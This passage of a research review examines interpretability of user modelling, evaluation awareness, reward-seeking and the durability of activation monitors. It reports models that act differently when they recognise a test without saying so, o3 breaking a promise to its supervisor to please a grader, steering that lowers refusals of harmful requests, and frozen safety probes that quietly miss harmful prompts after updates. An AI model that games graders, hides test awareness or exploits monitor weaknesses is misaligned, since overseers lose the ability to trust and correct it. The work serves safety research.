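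Evidence about the user from emojis and users' explicit statements about themselves typically reached the final token a little past the middle of the network, with a median crossing depth of about layer 16 of 28. For contractions and formality, the median was about layer 6.

The crossing depth doesn't show where the model turns the emoji into a guess about the user's gender. The early layers might associate the emoji with women at the emoji's position, and attention might then copy that guess to the end of the message around layer 16. Or attention might copy only the emoji's presence, which later layers then interpret. Both processes would produce the same crossing depth. Reading gender at the emoji's position, layer by layer, could help distinguish them.

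The crossing at layer 6 also does not mean that the model judges formality before gender. Expanding contractions hardly changed any of the readings, so there was little difference to trace, even though the researcher chose the ten pairs with the largest movement in each category. Expanding a contraction can also shift the position of every later token, which might cause a small early difference.

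Patching also showed only what changed the probe's reading. The researcher tested what changed the model's answer in one example, a request for advice on staying calm during turbulence. Adding an emoji changed the gender reading from 0.88 male to 0.90 female and made the answer focus more on anxiety and reassurance. Steering the reading back towards male removed the change in the answer. The emoji's effect on the reading was unusually strong, with a shift in log-odds of about 4.2, nearly seven times the average for an emoji.

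### Steering works best in a limited range of layers

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models that play users to test other AI systems. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 conversations, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's, and took the difference in mean activations. Adding this vector made the model write shorter and more casual requests. The effect was strongest at layers 11 to 13. At layer 11, it raised the requests' score for being user-like from 1.5 to 3.8 on a 5-point scale.

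This direction represents writing as a user, not who the user is. When the model played particular people, steering it along this direction exaggerated user-like behaviour and could override their profiles.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) provide the most detailed comparison of layers for demographics. They gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, with one name typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. The model approved about 27% of applications in each group. Yet the average difference between the groups' activations had a length of almost zero in the first layer, grew to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, and nearly disappeared in the last.

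Activations also grow with depth, so the length of the difference exaggerates the change. At layers 24 and 46, the difference was only about 1% of the size of a typical activation. Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied it by up to 40 before adding it back. At layers 18 to 24 of 48, this turned almost all approvals for White-name applicants into rejections, while steering at early and late layers had little effect. The relative size of the added difference was about the same at layers 24 and 46, so weaker steering can't explain the small effect at late layers.

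Adding the difference vector from layer 46 at layer 24 changed the decisions even at a multiplier of 10. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the late vector still carries relevant information, which the model has learned not to use. But the vector from layer 46 is much longer than the one from layer 24, so it may have changed the activations more even at the lower multiplier. Their comparison vectors, based on names from the same racial group, were also shorter than the main vector, so they don't fully control for length.

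The direction of the push seems to matter, because pushing approved Black-name applications the opposite way caused few rejections. Another possible explanation for the weak late effect is that the model has mostly made its decision by the middle layers, so the race information remains but no longer matters. But the late layers can still affect the decision, since training a tiny add-on to layer 37, with 5,888 weights, was enough to make the model discriminate by name.

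The sensitive layers vary by model. Qwen2.5-14B responded in later layers, where the strongest effect was on approved Black-name applications. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were unreliable because steering often made it choose neither of the two permitted answers.

Reading from one layer can work well even when editing that layer has a limited effect. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a Transluce report, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second language model to answer questions about the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. This decoder identified user attributes about as well from layer 15 alone as from all 32 layers. They then adjusted the activations until the decoder gave a different answer about the user, such as "Lebanon" instead of "Switzerland". The model's own answers usually changed too when they used the all-layer decoder, but changed much less when they used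 the single-layer one.

One possible reason is that many changes to layer 15 can alter the decoder's answer without affecting anything the model uses. When Choi and colleagues instead amplified neurons that influenced the model's own answers, the single-layer decoder followed the change about as well as the all-layer one. The information was therefore available at layer 15, but their way of editing it didn't work there. Other methods do steer from one layer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti changed the model's guess about where the user's parents came from by adding their race direction at the best probing layer.

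| Study | Model | What the direction represents | Where it can steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-chat | age, gender, education, status | layers 20–29 of 40, chosen on a few questions |
| Jeong and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 9B | writing as a user | best at layers 11–13 |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Gemma-3-12B | race suggested by a name | layers 18–24 of 48 |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | many user attributes | all layers together, poorly from layer 15 alone |

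### Does the model use its picture of the user?

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared conversations that hinted at a user's race, gender or age with neutral ones on the same topics. Both ended with a request for five films. They measured how far the hints moved the activation at the last token, relative to its length for the request alone:

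s = ‖A(with hints) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request only)‖

In the conditions where hints clearly changed the recommendations, a larger s usually meant a larger change, with correlations of up to 0.87. Yan and colleagues averaged s over the ten layers where patching the last token best reproduced the effect of the hints. This is a good way to find layers that carry the effect, but it doesn't show where the effect begins. The last layer's activation at that position determines the next word, so patching there would reproduce the effect even if the difference had formed much earlier.

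They then reduced the component of the activations along a hint's direction v:

h′ = h − α (h·v) v

In Mistral-7B, doing this for gender reduced the share of gender-stereotyped films by 17 percentage points and barely changed the share of race-stereotyped films. In Qwen3-8B, race and age stereotypes fell together. Setting α to 1 removes the component, but Yan and colleagues raised α as high as 5, which reverses the component and makes it four times its original size. The results at high settings therefore show that the direction can steer the model, but they are weaker evidence that the model normally relies on it.

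The direction may represent the topics in the hints rather than the user's identity. If someone mentions a Korean dish, the model may suggest Korean films because the conversation is about Korea. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the model infers an identity first.

A model can also infer something about a user and hardly act on it. In a behavioural test of frontier models, Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated that a user who had mentioned Aspen and boarding school earned $800,000 to $1 million, and that a user who worked double shifts earned about $85,000. Its salary advice to the two differed by only about 2%. Book and travel recommendations showed more stereotyping, so whether a model uses its picture of the user seems to depend on the question.

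We also can't rely on asking the model what it has inferred about the user. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* describes a model that encoded users' ages clearly but tended to answer "child" when asked. Steering layer 20 towards the correct age group made its answers more accurate.

### When inferred intent changes refusal

A model's picture of the user can also affect whether it refuses a request. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, looked for a compact summary of the user in the activations of three models, including OLMo-3-7B. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation. They then trained two small matrices so that a copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation would give the same answers as the original. One matrix compresses the activation at the last token of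 the conversation into 128 numbers, and the other writes those numbers into the copy.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt's position along the direction for user intent, which runs from adversarial to benign, predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.94. Steering towards benign intent cut refusals of a fixed set of harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Steering with random directions of the same length, or with a direction for the user's gender, had much weaker effects.

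Holmov and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on who the model takes the user to be as well as on the request. A simpler explanation also fits the results. People with bad intentions mostly make harmful requests, so the intent direction may partly represent the harmfulness of the request, which other experiments have already linked to refusal. Steering left the words of the request unchanged but may have changed how the model represented it. Comparing the intent direction with a harm direction would help distinguish the two explanations, as would training the intent direction on identical requests from users with different histories.

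Changing who the user appears to be is a more direct test. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *User awareness in frontier models*, found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 could be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they recognised the user as a particular AI researcher. The models rarely mentioned this in their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would probably miss it.

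Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on explicit statements such as "I'm a woman", as many earlier user probes were, do poorly on natural conversations. Their F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.98 to 0.99 on similar statements but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them, though they had an advantage because the labels were the model's own multiple-choice answers, which they had been trained to predict. Even so, the best layer for reading stated attributes may not be the best for reading what a model infers from an ordinary chat.

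### How to date the user model in training

None of these studies follows the user model through training checkpoints. The best clue to its origin comes from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who counted how often women and men appeared in different occupations and sports in a sample of OLMo's training text. These counts correlated with the gender that OLMo 2 1B inferred for users, at 0.80 for occupations and 0.78 for sports. The associations therefore probably come from pretraining, but the correlations don't show when the model learns them or when it first applies them to the user.

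Researchers could already use public OLMo checkpoints to find out where a model forms its picture of the user. The main difficulty is that a base model has no user in the usual sense. It does predict text by many different writers, so a suitable test would use letters, with pairs of sentences such as "I'm a woman and my neighbour is a man" and "I'm a man and my neighbour is a woman". Both contain the same words, so a probe could tell them apart only if the model connected the right description with the writer.

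Researchers could run these pairs through every layer of each checkpoint, including the untrained one, to find out when and where the writer's gender becomes readable. To test whether it is steerable, they could end each letter with "Best wishes," and measure

log p(female names) − log p(male names)

for the next word, with and without the probe's direction added. Even an early base model could do this, because it doesn't require following instructions. To test whether the model uses the information, they could swap activations between the two letters of a pair and see whether the predicted names change too.

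Repeating the measurements after SFT, DPO and RLVR, on natural conversations as well as letters, would show what post-training adds. If a direction that represents the writer late in pretraining also tracked the user in the finished assistant, the user model would come at least partly from learning to predict authors. If that direction failed on conversations where a newly trained probe worked, post-training would have changed how the model represents the user, or built a separate representation.

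## When does a model begin to represent that it is being tested?

Developers test a model to predict how it will behave in use, but the prediction can fail if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness". They measure it by asking the model whether an interaction was a test, counting how often it mentions being tested in its written reasoning, or reading its activations.

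The first two measures can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so the newer model would seem less aware of tests if judged by those mentions alone.

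### A probe built from 16 pairs of prompts

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) followed both the internal signal and the model's statements through four stages of OLMo 3. Their probe uses 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier steering study by Tim Hua and colleagues. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one contains a phrase like "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each layer, the probe's direction is the mean activation at the last token of the real-user prompts minus the same mean for the evaluator prompts, so a higher score means that a prompt looks more like real use and less like a test.

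Heidari and colleagues tested the probe on 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and 100 from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to be dishonest. In all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion weights, the probe's AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7. In both sizes of OLMo 3, the probe could already separate the two kinds of prompt in the base model. The scores rose after SFT and then changed little through DPO and RLVR, the stage that produces the finished reasoning model, Think.

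The direction also changed mainly at SFT. The directions from the SFT, DPO and Think models have cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) with the base model's direction. The harm directions in OLMo 3 also changed most at SFT. Some of the difference may come from formatting, because the probe reads the last token of a prompt in the model's chat format, and base models don't normally have a chat format.

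A cosine of 0.998 shows that the model processes these 32 short prompts in almost the same way from SFT onwards. The prompts state outright who is asking, so they don't measure whether the model stays equally good at recognising a test from subtle hints.

The study starts with the finished base model, so it shows only that the distinction becomes readable by the time that model is finished. Finding out when it first becomes readable would require running the probe on pretraining checkpoints and on an untrained model. The untrained model is needed as a baseline because MASK and WildChat prompts differ in topic, style and length, and differences of this kind let harmfulness probes score about 0.9 on an untrained network.

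### What the probe responds to

Heidari and colleagues think surface features are unlikely to dominate the direction, because the two prompts in each pair match in style, length and topic. But the test prompts aren't matched this way, so the direction could still reflect some other difference between role-play instructions and ordinary chat. As a control, they tried random directions, whose AUROCs averaged about 0.5. They would average 0.5 regardless, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn and their AUROCs add up to 1. The spread of the AUROCs was small, which counts against a surface explanation only if each run used a single random direction rather than averaging several.

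At several layers, especially in the OLMo models, the AUROC was below 0.5, so the probe rated the tests as more like real use than the real conversations were. In Nemotron 49B, averaging the score over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle and late layers. The activations there clearly distinguish the two kinds of prompt, but the probe ranks them in the wrong order. Heidari and colleagues had set their threshold using two other benchmarks, one of maths problems and one of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the probe's scores reversed on MASK. A monitor calibrated on maths problems could therefore miss honesty tests and flag ordinary chats. Deception probes show similar reversals.

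Probes can also respond to a prompt's format rather than its purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), by Viliana Devbunova, separates the two by presenting both tests and real requests in benchmark and casual formats. At every layer, a standard probe labelled more than 94% of the real requests in benchmark format as tests. A probe trained on pairs that separate format from purpose did learn to recognise tests.

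Models make the same mistake when asked directly. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had open models judge whether transcripts came from tests. Gemma 2 9B Instruct had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but only 0.508 on Devbunova's prompts, where the format doesn't indicate whether a prompt is a test. The best model on those prompts reached 0.622.

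If the probe measured what leads a model to mention a test, its score should predict which prompts produce such mentions. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate answers to 1,000 MASK prompts from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing the answer because of the test). The rank correlation between the probe score and these ratings was below 0.19 at every layer of every model. A random direction correlated more strongly with the ratings than the probe did in four of the six models, the exceptions being Qwen3-32B (0.188 for the probe against 0.134) and OLMo 3 7B (0.159 against 0.124).

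The low correlations are partly unavoidable, because mentions are rare. If a share p of the answers mention a test, a probe that ranked every one of them above all the others would have a correlation of only about

√(3p(1 − p))

OLMo 3 32B had the most answers rated above zero, at 6.1%, which gives a maximum of 0.41. Nemotron had 0.17%, which gives a maximum of 0.07. Comparing the probe with random directions avoids this problem, but the comparison is strict because each baseline is the highest value from several random directions.

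Donnelly and colleagues tested the same 16-pair direction against a better label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the sign "§" to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then used SFT and DPO to remove talk of evaluation from the model's reasoning. The sign shows whether the model treated each prompt as a test. Just before the reasoning began, the 16-pair direction predicted the sign with a median AUROC of 0.485 over four sets of prompts, no better than guessing. The best of ten probes reached 0.661.

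Yet steering the model by adding the same direction at six layers raised the share of HarmBench answers with the sign from 5% to 41%. The direction evidently affects whether the model treats a prompt as a test, even though its reading on a single prompt is nearly useless. However, the sign tracks a narrow kind of recognition. Without steering, it appeared in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice exam but only 5% of answers to HarmBench's harmful requests.

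Heidari and colleagues also used this direction to steer the models. Steering towards "test" raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in OLMo 3 7B and 0.2 in OLMo 3 32B. In OLMo 3 7B, the maximum effect grew with each stage of training. In OLMo 3 32B, it was highest in the base model, shrank after SFT and partly recovered in the Think model. The paper's summary that steering grows stronger at every stage therefore fits only the 7B model. They used random directions as a control for reading but not for steering.

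### When models begin to mention tests

In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) measured eval awareness from the model's written reasoning rather than its activations. They gave each checkpoint 444 safety prompts, such as harmful requests and jailbreaks, and sampled eight answers to each. A language model then flagged any reasoning trace that discussed whether the prompt might be part of a test.

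In about 1.2% of reasoning traces at the end of pretraining, the model said it was being tested. By then it completed a reasoning trace in 68% of attempts, up from none at the start, so the low rate doesn't simply reflect an inability to write one. Stated awareness was high throughout SFT, dropped sharply after DPO, and increased again during RLVR, about 1.5 times on average and 2 to 2.5 times on Fortress, the most realistic of the five benchmarks.

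Most of the increase at SFT probably comes from imitation. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote the example answers, and 21% of its answers to 6,735 safety prompts mentioned a possible test. A model trained on these answers will learn to write such remarks whether or not it can recognise tests.

The DPO data are more puzzling. For the same prompts, 8% of the preferred answers (from Qwen3-32B) mentioned a test, compared with 1.6% of the rejected ones (from Qwen3-0.6B). DPO favours whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, so it should have increased the mentions. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that they fell because 8% is still well below 21%. That would explain the fall if DPO trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, but DPO compares them with the rejected ones. The model may instead have picked up Qwen3-32B's general style of reasoning from the other 92% of pairs,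 which may include fewer remarks about tests than DeepSeek-R1's. Neither explanation has direct support yet. The data also come from the 7B model's training, while the RLVR checkpoints are from the 32B model.

Imitation can't explain the rise during RLVR, because that stage has no example answers. The rise is well supported. OLMo 3.1 differs from its predecessor, OLMo 3 32B Think, only in about three more weeks of RLVR, and an earlier study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found nearly twice as much stated awareness of being tested in OLMo 3.1. Ai2 has not released the answers the model produced during RLVR, so researchers can't check whether remarks about tests earned more reward.

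### Why the studies disagree about DPO

Heidari and colleagues found that the internal distinction hardly changed during DPO, while Bharadwaj and Kirk found a sharp drop in stated awareness. These results are compatible, because DPO can change what a model writes about tests without changing how it represents them. But the studies' results also conflict on what models write about tests. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) provide a third set of measurements for the 32B model in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*.

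| Stage | Internal distinction (Heidari and colleagues) | Stated, 7B and 32B (Heidari and colleagues) | Stated, 32B (Bharadwaj and Kirk) | Stated, 32B (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | readable | 0.5% and 0.9% | about 1.2% | not measured |
| SFT | stronger | 3.7% and 3.4% | high | moderate |
| DPO | about the same | 2.5% and 3.8% | much lower | similar to SFT |
| RLVR | about the same | 3.2% and 6.1% | rises about 1.5 times | much higher |

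Heidari and colleagues found that stated awareness fell at the DPO stage in the 7B model and rose from 3.4% to 3.8% in the 32B model. That rise is within sampling error for 3,000 answers, so the 32B results suggest no change.

Different prompts are one likely reason for the disagreement. Most MASK prompts have the model play a role and stick to a story, whereas Bharadwaj and Kirk used harmful requests. The DeepSeek-R1 answers that mention tests were responses to safety prompts, so SFT may have raised stated awareness most on prompts of that kind, leaving more for DPO to remove. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues also used harmful requests and found similar rates after SFT and DPO.

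The judges differ too. Heidari and colleagues told their judge to choose the lower rating when in doubt. A looser judge they tried, which rated awareness from 0 to 100, gave positive ratings to 57–67% of answers from the post-trained OLMo models, compared with 3–6% for the strict judge. Most of the extra cases were remarks about staying in character or following instructions. The researchers also cut off answers at 1,024 tokens, which would remove any mention of testing that comes late in a long reasoning trace.

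Bharadwaj and Kirk have published their traces, so running the other studies' judges on them would show how much the results depend on the judge. In all three studies, stated awareness in the 32B model increases during RLVR, but the effect of DPO is still unresolved.

### Does the best layer move as models grow?

In 2025, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* showed that linear probes can separate tests from real use in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues then applied similar probes to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights. They reported a power law, in which each doubling of model size multiplies measured awareness by the same factor.

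In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) points out that this law is based on only one or two model sizes for most families. He tested more sizes per family and recorded which layer gave the best score.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 96% |
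| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 98% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% |

The scores don't rise steadily with model size in either family, and in Gemma 2 they fall. With 400 test questions, each AUROC has a sampling error of about 0.025, so the drop from 0.792 to 0.690 in Qwen is too large to be sampling noise. These results are good evidence against a single law relating score to model size in all families, at least with this kind of probe.

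The best layer also moves from the end of the network towards the beginning as models grow, except in the smallest Qwen model. The two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion weights, peak near the middle. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the whole context more abstractly, so the distinction is available earlier.

The result for Qwen 14B suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the test questions differ in vocabulary. The model has 48 layers, so a depth of 2% is the first layer, and Manek's probe reads the residual stream before that layer has added anything. Each position then holds only its own token's vector, so averaging the probe's score over a prompt amounts to a weighted word count, as with harmfulness in an untrained model. Manek computes the probe's direction at the answer token, such as "A" or "B", so at this layer the direction can reflect only the vectors of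 those letters. An AUROC of 0.754 at this layer therefore can't be evidence of an abstract representation. In Qwen 32B, the best layer is only one layer later.

Nayan and colleagues found a less extreme pattern across 35 models, with the best probe layer at a median depth of 46%. When they asked models to classify transcripts, instruction tuning raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by only about 0.07. This fits the OLMo 3 results, where the internal signal became stronger at SFT. However, how well a model classified transcripts was almost unrelated to how well a probe could read its activations (rank correlation −0.11).

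### Behaviour can change without any mention of a test

A monitor that searches a model's reasoning for remarks about tests is useful only if the model makes such remarks whenever it changes its behavior because it recognizes a test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams checked this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, using two models trained to behave differently in tests. The models added type hints (optional labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to their Python code more often in tests than in real use.

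Montoya and colleagues resampled parts of the reasoning until no detectable remark about a test remained. The Nemotron model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and the smaller Qwen3.5 model 65.3 points more often. So a model can behave differently in tests without writing about being tested. Both models were deliberately trained to do this, so the experiment doesn't show how often other models do the same.

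Probes trained on examples without code still separated tests from real use in the cleaned answers, with an AUROC of 0.81 in Nemotron and 0.71 in Qwen3.5. These scores are higher than most of Donnelly and colleagues' results, but Montoya and colleagues used their probes to detect whether the prompt presented a test, while Donnelly and colleagues used theirs to predict whether the model would treat it as one.

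Feng and colleagues studied the same question in individual neurons, the units inside the feed-forward step. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, they looked for neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the same reasoning trace. They fixed 5,000 of these neurons at the average activity they had outside such sentences. Across their main experiments, which also included the OLMo 3 checkpoints, this reduced stated awareness of being tested from a range of 12.6% to 51.8% to at most 1.4%. Fixing random neurons had little effect.

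The intervention also made QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests, even in answers that would not have mentioned a test without it. The loss of test mentions accounted for only 4% to 10% of the decrease. Many of the neurons also write along the refusal direction, and when Feng and colleagues preserved that part of their output, about half of the lost refusals returned while mentions of tests stayed rare. A model may therefore refuse more when it mentions a test largely because the same neurons contribute to both. This also complicates steering experiments, because steering along a direction for "test" may change refusals directly.

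Steering had the opposite effect in another model. When Nayan and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards "test" at three layers, harmful requests succeeded more often, and when they pushed it towards "real use", those requests succeeded less often. The success rate changed by 7.5 percentage points.

### What reinforcement learning adds in frontier models

Stated awareness increased during RLVR in OpenAI's reasoning model o3, as it did in OLMo. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no such tasks. On ability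 tests, that share stayed at zero.

A broader kind of reasoning, about how a task is scored or monitored, increased on both sorts of test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call it metagaming, after players who use knowledge from outside a game to choose their moves. In a scenario about falsifying records, metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

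In that scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% of answers at a late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3, which had received alignment training. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the scoring.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs change about the grader, the program or model that scores its answers. They do this to avoid relying on what the model writes. They call sensitivity to these beliefs "reward-seeking". It corresponds to the strictest of the three senses of formation, in which behaviour depends on the concept.

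They fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the first style, in log-odds:

gap = log-odds(style, if the grader prefers it) − log-odds(style, if users prefer it)

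A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's taste over the users'. The method sets the two tastes in conflict because a model told only about the grader's might respond as if users shared it. In earlier trials without this conflict, the method failed to identify whom a model was trained to please.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, again without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew over training, whether the opposing side was users, OpenAI's leadership or invented EU laws. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed little. Those gaps should have grown too if later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

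They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

At the late checkpoint, the rate of 87% is close to the rate before the fine-tuning. Telling the model that the grader rewards finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour, while telling it that the grader rewards honesty made it keep most of its promises. This would be expected if the model already assumed that finishing the task earns the reward. The gap also widened in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report. However, the documents closely resemble the promise scenario, so the effect may differ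 in size in less similar situations.

These experiments show that behaviour came to depend on beliefs about the grader, but not where the model represents those beliefs. On that question, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on its own models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, an activation monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish training tasks that were easier to cheat on from those that were harder, and this internal difference grew over training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, which suggests that the model was using that representation to score well.

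## Can a detector built early be kept through later training?

Anthropic has already used an activation monitor to look for grader awareness during a model's training. If safety-relevant concepts form early, developers could in principle monitor them for almost the whole of training. Some harm-related meaning seems to be readable within about the first 1% of pretraining, and truth within the first 4%, long before the model refuses anything. A developer could build a detector then, keep it running, and notice a problem before it shows in the model's behaviour. Similarly, a detector at a shallow layer could raise an alarm before the model writes its answer.

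Finding a concept in a model is not in itself a warning, since a model has to represent harm to refuse harmful requests. A change would be a more useful warning, such as the model's answers scoring higher for malice than they did at the previous checkpoint. But scores from two checkpoints are comparable only if the detector measures the same thing at both.

### Freezing, refitting and mapping

Suppose a developer fits a linear probe and sets its threshold at checkpoint A, then continues training to checkpoint B. The simplest option is to keep using the probe unchanged. This requires no new data, but the probe fails if the concept's direction rotates far enough, as in the earlier example where the harm direction rotated 90 degrees.

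The developer could instead refit the probe on labelled examples at every checkpoint. Refitting lets the probe track a concept whose representation moves, but each new probe uses whatever best separates the examples at that checkpoint, so its score can stay steady even if the model changes what it does with the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a version of OLMo 3 7B through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from its context fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of a refit probe showed no clear trend.

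The remaining option is to map the new activations onto the old ones. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both checkpoints, records the activations h_A and h_B, and finds the matrix M that minimises

Σ_x ‖M h_B(x) − h_A(x)‖²

The old probe then takes M h_B as input instead of h_B. Mapping requires the old model or its stored activations, but no labels. But it can translate only what the old model represented. In the model organism that learned to conceal its exploits, the features for deflecting questions hardly distinguished the responses until the last stage of training, so an earlier probe could not have used them.

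### How often do frozen probes fail?

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two finished chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. These included quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-ons to the weight matrices. After quantization, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of cases, and about one probe in seven ended up below 0.70.

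Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests. Probes that separate dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous had large drops in 8%. The choice of updates may explain part of this pattern, because two of the seven fine-tuning conditions retrained how the model handles personal information.

In most cases the updated activations still contained the information. New probes trained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Mapping repaired all 111 cases that needed repair, although Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the loss or brought AUROC above 0.70.

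*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that detection in Qwen2.5-3B fell by roughly 8 to 10 AUROC points after refusal fine-tuning. Describing each activation by its position relative to shared reference points reduced this drop considerably. These relative positions stay the same when the whole space rotates.

Other frozen probes have stayed much more accurate. Tsatsos carried harmfulness probes from four base models to their instruction-tuned and distilled successors, and the probes' accuracy stayed similar. The angle between the old and new directions poorly predicted whether a probe still worked. Even at a large angle, a probe can work if the harmful and harmless averages are far enough apart relative to the spread of scores. For example, suppose the averages lie 10 units apart at the new checkpoint and the old direction has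 a cosine of only 0.3 with the line between them. The averages are still 3 units apart along the old direction. If scores vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC is about 0.98.

### A good ranking can hide a broken threshold

AUROC ignores the threshold, and a working monitor can't. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a threshold at which 1% of harmless prompts caused a false alarm. They then applied the frozen probe and threshold to the next public version of the same model, for 16 such updates. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, but the alarms changed a lot:

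| Update | False-alarm rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold exceeded by 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Suppose an update raises every prompt's score by one standard deviation, leaving the ranking unchanged. The threshold is then 1.33 standard deviations above the new average, and 9% of harmless prompts exceed it.

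The detector failed in a more dangerous way after the second Mistral update. It almost stopped flagging harmless prompts, which a developer could easily mistake for an improvement, but the share of harmful prompts it missed rose from 26% to 63%. Changes in the weights may not explain all of these results. The second Mistral version also handles long texts differently, and the OLMo 2 probe was given plain text in the base model but chat-formatted text after SFT.

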